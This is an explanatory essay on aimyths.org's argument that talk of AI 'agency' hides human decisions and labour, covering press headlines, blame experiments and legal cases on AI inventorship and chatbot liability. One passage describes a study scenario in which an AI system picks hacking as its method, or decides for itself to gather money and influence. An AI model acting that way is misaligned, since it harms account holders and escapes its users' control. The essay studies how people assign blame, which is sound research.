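# The aimyths.org argument that "AI has agency" is a myth

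## 2020: What aimyths.org says about AI and agency

AI Myths, or aimyths.org, is a website about eight common misconceptions about artificial intelligence (AI), including that AI is objective and that nobody can regulate it. Daniel Leufer, a philosopher by training who works on digital rights, launched it on 29 July 2020. One of its essays, "AI has agency", is about the habit of writing as though AI acts by itself. Leufer argues that people do these things using software, and that a sentence such as "AI designs cities" hides those people, which helps anyone who wants to avoid responsibility for the results.

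"Agency" can refer to more than one capacity to act. A being with human-like agency acts from its own desires and free choice. Goal-directed behaviour only requires adjusting to obstacles to reach an outcome. A chess program does this when it changes its plan after the opponent blocks it, and we need not assume that it wants to win. Leufer mainly rejects the idea that AI has human-like agency. He objects that such headlines suggest an artificial being that acts "of its own accord" and has desires to act on.

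The essay makes three claims without separating them, though they need different evidence. The description claim is that AI systems do not act of their own accord, and that people use them to do things. The concealment claim is that wording that makes AI the actor hides human decisions and labour. The responsibility claim is that those who design and deploy a system must answer for what it does. How the systems work bears on the description claim. The concealment claim is partly about readers, so only a study of readers could fully confirm it. The responsibility claim is a moral and legal one.

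### How the site came about

Leufer traces the project to a 2019 session in Tunis at RightsCon, the digital rights conference run by Access Now. People from civil society, international institutions, governments and companies were trying to coordinate their work on AI and human rights. They found that they all spent a great deal of time refuting misconceptions, he recalls in Access Now's *Can we move beyond the AI hype to defend human rights?*, and they drew up a list of the worst. Leufer was then applying for a fellowship from the Mozilla Foundation and the Ford Foundation, and the list became his project. Access Now hosted him from October 2019 to July 2020.

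Leufer followed the session with a survey in which people could rank the myths and add their own. His call for answers, Mozilla Foundation's *Dismantling AI Myths and Hype*, already uses the method of the later essay. He took the statement that an AI system had discovered a new type of drug and rewrote it to say that a team of researchers had used machine learning to help speed up the discovery. He also told readers to ask whose interests the overselling serves. According to AI Myths' *The project*, the survey and further consultations led to the final eight topics. Leufer asked people already concerned with the subject which myths did the most harm, so the survey shows what that group found damaging, not how many members of the public believe that AI has agency.

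### The headline about designing cities

Leufer opens with three headlines. One announced a drug "developed by AI", and another announced that a Google AI had created its own "child" AI. The third, which he criticizes at length, was "AI can now design cities, but should we let it?" from the American business magazine Fast Company.

The system was FaceLift, which researchers at Nokia Bell Labs in Cambridge and King's College London built to turn pictures of ugly streets into beautiful ones and to explain the difference. Joglekar, Quercia and colleagues (2020) describe it in *FaceLift*. They started with data from Place Pulse, a website where volunteers see two Google Street View pictures at a time and choose which place looks more beautiful, safer or more boring. About 82,000 volunteers had made 1.2 million comparisons of 110,000 pictures from 56 cities. The researchers kept the roughly 20,000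 scenes with at least three judgments on beauty, converted the comparisons into scores, labelled the high scorers beautiful and the low scorers ugly, and discarded those in between. That left too few pictures to train on, so they added shots of the same places from other angles and from 10 to 60 metres away, keeping the more distant shots only if they still resembled the original.

With this collection they trained a classifier, a neural network that sorts a street scene into one of the two classes. On pictures held back for testing it matched the label 73.5% of the time. A second network, the generator, produces a picture G(f) from f, a list of numbers describing a scene. Given an ugly street, the program looks for the f that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

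C(G(f)) − λ‖f‖

Here C is the strength of the classifier's "beautiful" response to the picture, and the second term is a penalty, with weight λ, that stops the numbers in f from growing without limit. The search starts from the street's own f. If it had started from random numbers, it would have produced an average beautiful scene unrelated to the street.

The generated picture looks artificial, so the program returns the Street View photograph closest to it. The beautiful street in the result is therefore a place that already exists. Other image-recognition software then lists what the two real scenes contain, so a planner can see which elements the change would add or take away. Leufer's summary, in which researchers analyse survey data and then edit images of ugly streets, leaves out the replacement of the generated picture with a real photograph, but it is far more accurate than the headline.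 The Fast Company story was also more accurate than its headline. Its opening lines described FaceLift as something that "allows scientists and urban planners" to redesign the look of streets, and only later did it describe "FaceLift AI" as beautifying scenes on its own.

Leufer rewords the headline to make researchers the subject, saying they have a program that can help with urban design because it processes data on people's likes and dislikes. He admits that this sounds less promising, but he cares more about how it changes the second half of the headline, "Should we let it?" That question invites some curiosity about what a machine would design, especially since most people have suffered from bad human planning. When it becomes "Should we let them?", the researchers are in the same position as anyone else who wants to rebuild a street, and an obvious question is whose taste their program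 has learned. If the raters were mostly young, white and middle class, Leufer writes, the tool could further gentrification.

Joglekar and colleagues partly answer this question. The volunteers came from 162 countries, both developed and developing, and the researchers consider it reasonable to expect that the size and variety of the data keep bias small. They add that, to their knowledge, no independent group had yet systematically analysed the biases of Place Pulse. Their expectation does little to address Leufer's worry, because the volunteers were still people who chose to rate streets on a website, and someone living on a street has no more say in its score than a stranger on another continent. The FaceLift paper leaves the question open.

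The same paper also describes decisions and labour that the headline omits. The researchers chose to study beauty and set safety aside. They also decided how alike two pictures had to be, and which five features of a good street, including walkability and green space, to judge the results by. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, ten cents a task to say which of two scenes was more beautiful. The workers picked the scene that was supposed to be beautiful 77.5% of the time. So there were decisions and labour to hide, which is half of the concealment claim. The other half is that readers ask fewer questions when a headline leaves out the decisions and labour, and Leufer supports this only with "I'm willing to bet".

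### Hidden decisions

Leufer considers the city headline fairly harmless. He worries more about systems that affect people's freedom, health or income, and he insists that none of these pulls its outputs "out of thin air". To describe the decisions involved, he quotes *Black-Boxed Politics*, an article he had co-written six months earlier. In it, Foryciarz, Leufer and Szymielewicz (2020) hold the owners of AI systems and their data scientists responsible for automating the task at all, for keeping an objective that fails to produce a fair outcome, for deploying a system whose bias they could not avoid, and for the data they choose, even when they had little choice.

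Their main example comes from American hospitals. A study in the journal *Science* found that a program for selecting patients for extra care recommended healthier White patients over Black patients with greater medical need. The designers had treated high healthcare costs as a sign of high need, but American hospitals spend less on Black patients. Foryciarz and colleagues then imagine a data scientist, Jasmine, whose hospital has more than 1,200 patients and 50 places on such a scheme. Before she can write a formula, the doctors have to tell her what makes a patient "needy", which might be old age, diabetes, or having no relatives to help. They also have to say whether it is worse to miss a sick patient or to admit a healthy one, and which data she may use. Once she has turned their answers into a formula, the program will print 50 names. The hospital could then announce that "the AI selected"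 those patients, which would leave out nearly everything a rejected patient might want to dispute.

Sometimes the concealment has little to do with grammar. Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, asked for the ethics report on iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project meant to detect lies at the border. The authorities refused, partly because they considered the report commercial information. A journalist who wrote about the project using a human subject for every verb would still not have had access to the report.

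Leufer calls the general failing "sociotechnical blindness", a term from Johnson and Verdicchio's *Reframing AI Discourse* (2017). It means failing to see the people who take part in making an AI system and the choices that go into it. Johnson and Verdicchio were describing AI researchers, who in their view come to believe that the systems became what they are without human intervention. Leufer applies the term to public discussion as a whole.

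As a remedy, Johnson and Verdicchio propose distinguishing computational artefacts from AI systems. A computational artefact is a program, the machine it runs on and any sensors or motors. An AI system is this artefact plus the people who work with it and the social arrangements that give its output a meaning. For example, a drone with instructions to select targets and fire is an artefact. The system also includes the people who decide when to launch it, those who monitor it and can call it back, and the governments that regard a strike as an act of war. An AI system defined this way cannot act without people, because people are part of it. The definition therefore can't be used to prove the description claim, since the claim is already built into it. It is still a good guide to where an investigator should look, and Johnson and Verdicchio do not deny that an artefact can determine its own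 course of action while it runs.

### Hidden labour

Saying "AI did it" can hide people's work as well as their decisions. The writer and film-maker Astra Taylor coined "fauxtomation" for automation that is partly a sham. Her examples, which Leufer quotes, include shoppers who scan and bag their own groceries and virtual assistants that turn out to have people behind them. She writes that we mistake this for real automation and so come to think machines are smarter than they are. Irina Raicu, who directs the internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, thinks some companies treat the hidden humans as an interim step to keep a product on the market until the automation improves, according to the university's *A Brief History of Automatons That Were Actually People*.

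Leufer applies the idea to the underpaid work of labelling data (attaching to each example the answer a program should learn) and to the people who clean up after algorithmic errors. His most detailed example is the voice assistant. In 2019, users of Amazon's Alexa, Google's Assistant and Apple's Siri learned that people were listening to some of their recordings. The reviewers heard conversations with doctors, couples having sex, and drug deals. Foryciarz and colleagues describe poorly paid overseas workers who had access to intimate conversations, and remark that none of this surprised anyone who knew how companies train such assistants. Reviewers listen to samples to find out where and why the device went wrong.

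These cases affect the description claim differently. "The AI answered" is false if a person secretly types the assistant's replies, but true and incomplete if software answers and a person later checks a sample of the answers. Data labelling and the review of recordings are cases of the second kind. They are strong evidence that ordinary talk about AI hides labour, but they don't show whether the software, once trained, does the task by itself.

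Leufer also quotes with approval Taylor's rewording of "Robots are taking our jobs", which says that capitalists invest in robots in order to weaken and replace workers and grow richer. Taylor writes that the original phrase "gives technology agency it doesn't (yet?) possess". With "yet?", she allows that technology may one day have agency, but her point about who buys the robots, and why, would hold either way.

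### The headline rephraser and the advice to writers

The essay comes with a small interactive program, the headline rephraser, which displays a bad headline and then a replacement when the visitor presses "debunk". Mozilla Foundation's *AI Myths*, the launch announcement, gives the example of a real headline, "Would AI be better at governing than politicians??", which becomes a question about whether "unelected people who hide behind a smokescreen of technology" would govern better than elected people.

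Leufer calls these rewrites slightly cheeky. This one puts people back into the sentence but also accuses them of hiding, which the original gave no grounds for. The rewritten FaceLift headline is a better model because a FaceLift researcher could accept it. The habit of describing AI as an agent is hard to break even in the announcement, where the Mozilla Foundation explains that the myth diffuses accountability but writes of cases "when AI does something harmful".

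Leufer first advises writers not to say "an AI". He cites a free online course, *Elements of AI*, which argues that AI is a discipline like biology, and nobody says "a biology". This is the weakest of his recommendations, because a person who says "an AI" usually means one of the field's products, which can be counted. "An AI system" would meet the course's objection but could still be the subject of any misleading verb.

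Naming the technique is more useful. Leufer would replace "AI can now read your text messages" with a statement that researchers can use natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, to scan messages. He thinks even replacing "AI" with "machine learning" makes most stories more accurate. He expects some to object that this will make stories duller, and replies that often it should, because hype had made them interesting. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) finds that "artificial intelligence" is still used for unrelated technologies, including those that predict protein shapes, play chess, translate text and match photographs, as well as large language models.

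Leufer also passes on guidelines from Skynet Today, a website that had surveyed AI researchers on press coverage. The guidelines advise writers to state what humans do and exactly what the task is, report failures as well as successes, and avoid implying autonomy where there is none. Only the advice to state the human role concerns the concealment of human involvement. A sentence such as "Machine learning can now read your text messages" names a technique but still doesn't mention the people involved.

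### Responsibility without the first claim

Leufer moves quickly from the point that human decisions shape every AI system to the conclusion that humans must answer for it. But humans can be responsible for an AI system whether or not it has agency, as an example in the essay shows. Rachel Jang, then a student at Harvard Law School's Cyberlaw Clinic, wrote the last part, which deals mainly with patents and legal personality, the status of being able to hold rights and duties. She suggests that existing law may already cover harm by AI systems, for example through vicarious liability, under which one party is liable for the acts of another. An employer may have to pay for a courier's careless driving, even though the courier is a full agent with desires and free choices. If an owner can be liable for an AI system in the same way, as Jang proposes, the owner would remain liable even if the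 system turned out to have agency.

The first claim doesn't establish the third either. Even if every AI system is a mere tool that somebody used, the blame might lie with the user, the maker or the seller, and in some cases perhaps with no one. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 for this last possibility, a "responsibility gap". He imagined a robot dog that learns to save its battery by galloping and then runs into a child, which he thought nobody could have foreseen. Johnson and Verdicchio reply that the designers gave the dog the goal of saving power and the ability to gallop, so they should also have given it the goal of avoiding obstacles. This is convincing for the dog, since any designer should expect a child in a living room. It is less convincing as a general answer, because it works only where a competent designer could have foreseen the harm. Where no one could, there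 must be some other reason to hold someone liable, such as the profit they draw from the system. Petar Radanliev takes a middle course in *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence*. He describes people delegating moral authority to artificial agents, but still traces the ethical failures to human design choices and arrangements for accountability.

A company gives up very little by accepting the description claim on its own. Google's *Exploring 6 myths*, a leaflet with an aim much like Leufer's, says that AI systems are narrow and brittle and "lack true agency or creativity", and that researchers have built tools to recognise patterns. Jang, too, wrote that a system which did one task well usually had to start again after the slightest variation. The remark about narrowness is now out of date, because a single language model can translate, write software and do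 mathematics. But a broad range of skills is not evidence of desires or free choice, so the denial of human-like agency did not depend on AI systems being narrow.

In presenting the project, Leufer warned that "in no case is there a simple, straightforward refutation" of the eight myths; the site would refute the obvious misconceptions and then introduce more complex perspectives. With agency, the obvious misconception is that FaceLift or Alexa has wishes. The harder question is whether a program can have goals without an inner life. In *Black-Boxed Politics*, Foryciarz and colleagues tie the two together. They allow that one might speak of an AI system's own "aims, goals or intentions" if somebody built one with self-awareness or consciousness, which they considered science fiction. This leaves out a program that works around obstacles to reach an outcome but has no inner life, which is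 neither a statistical model of the kind they describe nor a conscious machine. The essay on agency doesn't address such programs either, and had little need to, since its leading example is a street-picture program.

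## 2020 to 2026: Whether wording changes whom people blame

Six weeks after Leufer launched aimyths.org, the Guardian ran an opinion column headed "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had generated the text. The column gave Leufer a new example of a headline that hides people's work, but he was still only guessing that such headlines lead readers to ask fewer questions. Several psychologists have since run experiments on how people assign blame when an AI system is involved, and their results only partly support the claim that such wording conceals people's role.

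### The Guardian's robot columnist

The Guardian's editors asked GPT-3 for about 500 words, in simple language, on why humans have nothing to fear from AI. They supplied an opening paragraph in which the writer introduces itself as an artificial intelligence. GPT-3 produced eight essays, and the editors admitted in a note under the column that they had picked the best parts of each. They published neither their edits nor the original essays, according to The Next Web's *The Guardian's GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020).

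Tobitt (2020), in *Guardian opinion editor was 'blown away' by AI-written comment piece*, names the people who produced the column. Amana Fontanella-Khan, the Guardian's US opinion editor, commissioned it. Liam Porr, a computer science student at Berkeley, ran the model eight times because the quality of its output varied, and Fontanella-Khan combined the passages she found most thought-provoking. Readers shared the result more than 46,000 times. The column itself obscured its origins, with its narrator claiming in a passage reprinted by RMIT, an Australian university, "I taught myself everything I know just by reading the internet".

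Leufer called the column "an absolute joke" and rewrote the headline on Twitter. The Russian state broadcaster RT quoted his version in *Guardian touts op-ed on why AI takeover won't happen*. It said that no robot wrote the article and that a machine learning system produced "8 substandard, barely-readable texts" from a prompt with the exact structure the Guardian wanted. Leufer could not have read those texts, so he was guessing at their quality, and Fontanella-Khan said any one of them would have been fine to publish. Like the headline rephraser's line about politicians, his version adds an accusation the writer can't support. It also leaves out Porr. A more informative headline would have been "An editor assembled this article from eight texts that a student generated with GPT-3."

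Fontanella-Khan defended the editing by saying that the paper does the same with human writers, pulling out the best arguments from the pieces they send in. Leufer asked whether journalists generally submit eight poor versions for an editor to choose from. Charlie Beckett, who ran a journalism and AI project at the London School of Economics, thought the column was a reasonable piece of journalism but found it odd that the paper mentioned the human programming, prompting and editing only at the end. The headline therefore hid that human work from anyone who stopped reading before the note. Nobody measured how many readers stopped there or what they concluded.

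### Whether correcting the wording can help

When AI Myths was new, a columnist for the technology news site ZDNet predicted that it was "bound to fail". The columnist argued that people have myths as a response to the unknown, and that taking the myths away may leave them with nothing. In the columnist's view, most people have no idea how AI works, and Leufer's team had collected bad headlines without, it seemed, asking ordinary people what they knew. AI Myths blamed misconceptions for making AI opaque to the public, but the columnist thought this was backwards and that the misconceptions arose because scientists, companies and journalists had never explained the subject. The column recommended that journalists start with the computer, and with how a program can begin by counting things and gradually improve its estimate of a probability.

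The columnist accepted the description claim, reasoning that AI runs on a computer and a computer is a tool, and disputed only the remedy. That objection is weaker than it looks when applied to the myth of agency, because Leufer does offer a replacement for that myth. A reader can understand that a hospital chose a formula for ranking patients without knowing how the computer adjusts it. But the columnist may be right that what people already know about AI matters more than the verbs in a headline.

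Others have continued to campaign against agentive wording, sentences that make the AI the doer. In *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, written for the American campaign group the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) argue that such wording draws attention away from the developers who should answer for harm. They suggest replacing "The chatbot changed its mind" with "The chatbot produced inconsistent outputs". The new sentence no longer implies that the chatbot has a mind, but the chatbot is still its subject and it still doesn't mention a developer.

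*Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (Brookings, 2026) makes proposals for lawmakers that are closer to Leufer's. It recommends that statutes describe systems as scoring, ranking or classifying, and use "decide" only for the person or institution whose act has legal or material effects. Instead of writing that "AI verifies identity", an agency could name the contractor that deploys a face-matching program, the developer that trained it and the thresholds it uses. Brookings expects such precision to help only "at the margin".

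Anoush Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, is more concerned with the description claim. *AI is not an agent* (Margaryan, 2025) responds to the historian Yuval Harari, who had said on television that AI is an agent and not a tool. Margaryan argues that an agent must act with forethought and intention and reflect on what it does, and that machines currently cannot do this. Margaryan also rejects talk of "collaboration" with AI, because collaborators need comparable powers of intention and moral responsibility. These arguments are about human-like agency, so they don't settle whether readers excuse a company when a journalist makes its software the subject of an active verb.

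### Describing an AI as a tool or as an artist

Psychologists already had evidence that grammar can affect blame. Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky had people read about a tablecloth catching fire as a Mrs Smith reached for her napkin. Some read that she "toppled the candle", and others read that "the candle toppled". The first group blamed her more and held her liable for more money. Another team replicated the result in 2022.

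The first experiment to test this for AI came out a month after AI Myths. Its story was based on *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait that Christie's sold in 2018 for $432,500, more than forty times its estimate. A Paris collective called Obvious had selected the picture, printed it and put it up for sale, though Christie's advertised it as "not the product of a human mind". Obvious had apparently used a lightly adapted version of code by Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old artist who received none of the money.

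In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) gave a similar story to about 320 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. For half of them, the story described the AI as a tool used by a human artist, and for the other half, as an artist itself. The story also had an artist who trained the algorithm, a curator who chose the picture and took it to auction, a technologist who created the learning algorithm, and a crowd whose work supplied its inputs. Participants then rated how responsible each was for the outcome, either a prestigious sale or a fine for breach of copyright.

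People who read about an AI artist held the AI more responsible and the human artist less, as the concealment claim would predict, but they also held the technologist more responsible. When they divided $400,000 in awards or fines among the humans, they likewise gave the artist a smaller share and the technologist a larger one. Describing the system as an agent therefore helped the person who used it and hurt the person who built it, at least when there was a fine to pay. Readers may have held the technologist more responsible because they were impressed that someone could build such a brilliant machine. For a company that both builds and deploys its system, as Amazon does with Alexa, the two effects might cancel out.

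In the story, the crowd most closely resembles the data labellers whose work Leufer says we overlook. Participants gave it the least credit of the four human parties whichever description they read, and the description made no clear difference to its share. The experiment provides little evidence that agentive wording reduces the credit such workers receive, although participants had read that the crowd existed.

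Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that the two stories differed in more than their wording. In one, a human manipulated a tool, and in the other, the AI took independent actions. Participants who thought the human artist had done less in the second story were right to hold that artist less responsible. Testing the effect of wording alone requires keeping the events the same.

### The same accident in two wordings

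*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) came much closer to this. Petersen and Almor recruited psychology and linguistics students at the University of South Carolina and kept the 122 who finished and could recall the story they had read. In the story, a company called Health A.I. releases a language model, "Dr. A.I.", which recommends a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several people go to hospital and one dies. In the version that 57 students read, Dr. A.I. "tried to provide" good advice and then "made an error when it recommended" the cure. The other 65 read that the company had created a model "designed to provide" good advice, and that a recommendation "was generated" by it. Each student rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients separately on a scale up to 100.

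| Average responsibility | AI as agent | AI as instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| Patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

These averages are almost the same, and the small difference for the company is opposite to what the concealment claim predicts. Yet Petersen and Almor conclude that agentive wording led all participants to hold the company less responsible.

The conclusion comes from a different analysis, an ordinal model, which treats the ratings as ordered steps and estimates how each factor changes the chance of a higher one. Petersen and Almor used it because many students had chosen 0, 50 or 100, which makes an average a poor description of the group. They also let the effect of wording vary with the students' self-rated experience of AI. Only students with little experience blamed the AI more under the agentive wording (p = 0.032). Wording also affected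 how much students blamed the company (p = 0.036), and this effect varied with experience (p = 0.015).

Such a model can detect effects that an average hides. If one wording makes novices blame the company more and experienced people blame it less, average blame may be the same for both wordings even though everyone reacted. But the model's estimate for wording alone applies to people at the zero point of the experience measure, so it isn't evidence that readers in general blamed the company less. The two company estimates also have opposite signs (z = −2.01 for wording and 2.42 for its interaction with experience). Normally this would mean that the difference shrinks, and may reverse, as experience rises, but Petersen and Almor describe it as growing. The data are stronger evidence that the effect of wording varies between people than that wording reduces blame for companies.

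The stories may also have hidden an effect of wording on how much students blamed the company. Both ended with families preparing a large lawsuit against Health A.I., so every student knew whom the victims blamed. The wordings were not perfectly matched either, since only the agentive version called the recommendation an error.

Experience with AI made a larger difference than wording. The quarter of students with the least experience gave the AI an average blame score of 59.6, and the quarter with the most gave it 33.8. This fits the ZDNet columnist's view that knowledge matters more than phrasing, but experience did not correlate with how much students blamed the company. The sample also had few experts, with a median experience of 10 out of 100.

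### An AI called Tony, who plays the guitar

In December 2020 Stanford's hospital gave early doses of the COVID-19 vaccine to 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians, while the list for those doses included some administrators and people working from home. Its leaders apologised and blamed a "very complex" algorithm. The residents protested, some chanting "Algorithm sucks". *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) opens with this episode and reports three studies on whether people who see a mind in an AI system shift blame from humans to it.

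In the first study, Joo showed 180 people stories based on real incidents, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas. Participants divided responsibility, in percentages, among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. For each extra point of mind they saw in the AI, on a seven-point scale, they gave the AI 3.8 percentage points more responsibility and the company about 3 fewer. This was a correlation, so Joo next tried to change how much mind people saw. Some participants read about Tay, an AI that ranked medical workers for vaccination and was described as a tall 30-year-old man who had a dog and liked *Star Wars*. This time, participants rated each party's responsibility separately from 1 to 7. Those who read about Tay blamed the AI more than those who read about a nameless program, but they didn't blame the company any less.

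In the third study, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a small child. For half of them, the AI was named Tony and described as a fun-loving guitarist who could "make intentional decisions". Joo went back to asking participants to divide up 100% of the blame. Those who read about Tony gave the AI a larger share and the company a smaller one than the other half did, as in the earlier result.

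When participants divide a fixed total of blame, giving more to one party leaves less for the others. Suppose someone thinks a company deserves 8 units of blame and its AI 2, so the company's share is 80%. The same person then reads about Tony's guitar and raises the AI's blame to 4. The company still deserves 8 units, but its share has dropped to 67%. A smaller share can therefore mean that the participant blames the company less, or only that they blame the AI more. Separate ratings can distinguish the two, and Joo, who used them, found no drop in the company's blame. That result is not decisive either, because a technical fault showed many participants one story instead of two, and the study used different stories from the third study.

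The third study's result for the company is also fragile because it depends on a one-tailed test, which counts a difference only in the expected direction and so halves the p-value. Joo reported p = 0.045, but a two-tailed test would give about 0.09, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. A one-tailed test is reasonable for a prediction made in advance, but Joo had left open which of the human parties would benefit.

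These studies tested the effect of what people were told about an AI, not the effect of making it the subject of a verb. Participants read personal details, such as a dog or a favourite film, or a claim that Tony could make intentional decisions, none of which a journalist supplies by writing "the AI recommended". Joo's third story also introduced a programmer, Hana, and a management team that shared the final decision on each video. Participants read about these people and answered a question about each, so they could hardly overlook them. Leufer worried about readers who never learn that such people exist. To test that, someone would have to show people a headline and record what they ask next.

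### When the system does something different

People's judgments change far more when the story changes what the system does. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, wrote three versions of a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. In the first, a user tells the system to make money by hacking. In the second, the user only asks for money, and the system picks the method. In the third, the system decides for itself to gather money and influence. Between 52 and 56 people read each version and rated how much the user and the system were to blame, each on a scale from 0 to 100.

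| Who chose what | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| User chose goal and method | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| User chose goal, AI chose method | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| AI chose goal and method | 73.2 | 49.4 |

Participants blamed the user 37 points less when the AI chose the method. They rated each party's blame on a separate scale, so blaming one more did not require blaming another less. A user who asks for money has done something different from a user who orders a robbery, so it would be wrong to call this drop in blame concealment. If a system does pick the method, a report that presents the system as the actor is accurate on that point, though still incomplete.

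Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the human carried it out. Participants judged the human to be more of a cause than the AI, even where the two had performed the same action. When the researchers added the developer to the story, participants considered the developer an important cause despite the developer's distance from the hacking, and they judged the user, but not the AI, to be less of a cause than before. People readily held the developer responsible, as they had the technologist in the art experiment.

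People can blame a person more for a team's mistake when that person's partner is an AI. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked 1,801 people in four studies about a two-member bank team that had made a mistake over loans, in some versions by discriminating against applicants. Nothing in the story showed which member was at fault. Participants gave a human member 7 to 14 points more responsibility, out of 100, when the partner was an AI than when it was another human, even when they had to imagine being that member themselves. The researchers attributed this to a belief that the AI had less autonomy. How much mind participants saw in the AI did not explain the effect. The studies were not preregistered, but the difference appeared in all four.

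This fits with the hacking experiment if people assume that a machine follows orders until a story tells them it chose. Most people would then need little persuading of the description claim, but they may still blame the wrong human. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person who absorbs blame in this way a "moral crumple zone", and Epstein and colleagues give the example of an airline clerk whom passengers shout at when a flight is cancelled. The loan officer at the bank is in much the same position. The team includes neither the managers who installed the system nor the company that sold it, and changing the headline from "AI rejects loan applicants" to "Loan officer rejects applicants" would give it a human subject without mentioning either of them.

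## 2017 to 2026: Whether the law treats AI as an actor

Unlike participants in an experiment, courts have to decide who pays. Jang's part of the "AI has agency" essay, which Leufer edited, addresses that decision by asking who would gain if a privately developed AI system could hold copyright or have legal personality. Jang thinks it would probably be the developer, who could let the system answer "for its actions" and so avoid paying for them. Court rulings can't prove the responsibility claim, which is partly moral, but they can show whether the law is consistent with it. They also help test Jang's fear that treating a system as an actor would free its developer from responsibility.

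### Electronic persons

In 2017 the European Parliament called on the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to explore a status of "electronic persons" for robots that make "smart autonomous decisions". AI Myths recounts that more than 150 European experts signed an open letter against the idea. They thought the proposal overestimated what robots could do, and they rejected its premise that nobody could prove liability for a robot's damage. The Commission left electronic persons out of its plans for AI. The experts' point about capabilities has weakened as the systems have improved, but this doesn't affect their point about liability.

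Jang also lists arguments for giving AI systems more legal status. One is that neural networks often surprise their own programmers, so some people infer that a system's decisions are independent of its makers, who shouldn't have to answer for them. Another is that the law should reflect the role a system plays, and an article on medical AI proposes a status "akin to personhood" for this reason. Neither is a good reason to excuse the maker. A company that sells a product it can't predict has chosen to do so, and a surgeon's role in an operation doesn't stop a patient from suing the hospital.

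The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argues that American company law already allows AI programs something close to legal personality. In his example, a founder sets up a limited liability company and signs an agreement that the company will buy, sell and sign whatever a certain program selects, with no human managing it. The program is not a legal person, but it can in effect own property and make contracts through the company, which is one. Jang notes that little authority supports this view so far, and thinks a new kind of legal personality would only add confusion.

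Bayern's company is the most plausible way for Jang's fear to come true. Owners of such a company don't normally pay its debts themselves, so someone harmed by the program might win a case against a company with no money to pay them. But a founder could get the same protection with a human manager, because it comes from limited liability and the company's lack of money, whether or not anyone believes the program is an agent.

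Marshall (2023), in *No legal personhood for AI*, opposes legal personality for AI, arguing that a legal person must have its own interests, exercise its own agency and be accountable, and that AI meets none of these conditions. This reasoning is close to the description claim. The conditions are too strict, because Marshall also notes that corporations and nature already have forms of legal personality, and a river exercises no agency. A parliament could give legal personality to a program that has no human-like agency, so disproving such agency doesn't settle the legal question.

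### The inventor called DABUS

Stephen Thaler, an American technologist, applied for patents on a drinks container and a light for search operations, and listed his AI program, DABUS, as the inventor. The European and British patent offices refused the applications in 2020. Jang thought the dispute mattered beyond patents, because inventor status might make it easier for an AI system to enter contracts and file lawsuits.

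Thaler continued to lose in court. In Thaler v. Vidal, a US appeals court held that the Patent Act requires inventors to be human beings, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2022). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2023, according to Managing IP's *SCOTUS rejects plea to review DABUS decision*. Britain's Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him that December, writing that "DABUS is not a person at all," but it left open whether anyone can patent an advance that a machine makes autonomously (Insurance Journal, 2023). The English High Court has since dismissed another attempt, according to Pinsent Masons' *High Court rejects new bid over Thaler’s AI invention patent*.

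Australia was an exception for a time because a judge there accepted that an AI system could be an inventor. The application has since failed, according to Managing IP's *Australia’s top court kills DABUS and landmark AI inventor ruling*. Thaler also tried to register a copyright with his software as the author. The US Supreme Court refused to hear that case too, which ended his appeals, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

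These courts agree with Jang about inventors, but their rulings are little help on blame because they interpret what "inventor" or "author" means in a statute. British law requires an inventor to be a natural person, which also rules out companies, yet companies often pay damages. The cases are better evidence for Jang's suspicion about who benefits. Thaler named DABUS as the inventor but wanted the British patents for himself, as the machine's owner. The law firm Baker Botts reports that the court found owning DABUS did not entitle him to them.

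### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, on the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied within the 90 days. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline would not refund the difference between the price Moffatt paid and the reduced fare.

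The Civil Resolution Tribunal, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 for the difference in fares. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but hadn't explained why. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, thought this amounted "in effect" to calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The case became famous because the airline had supposedly made that claim itself. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI and liability, reprints a BBC report that attributes Rivers's words to Air Canada.

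The airline's actual argument would have been just as odd if a human clerk had given Moffatt the wrong rule, since companies routinely answer for what their staff tell customers. Rivers found that the chatbot was part of the website, that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. These findings made the airline itself liable for negligent misrepresentation, so Rivers didn't need to put the chatbot in the same category as a clerk.

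Moffatt is a small-claims decision, so other courts may give it little weight. The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) considers it an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Air Canada also relied on contract terms that it never showed the tribunal. Low (2024), in an email discussion among lawyers titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, asked whether such terms would have been upheld against a consumer. A company with a well-drafted contract might try to avoid paying without making any argument about its chatbot's agency.

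### Two ways to make someone pay for a wrong answer

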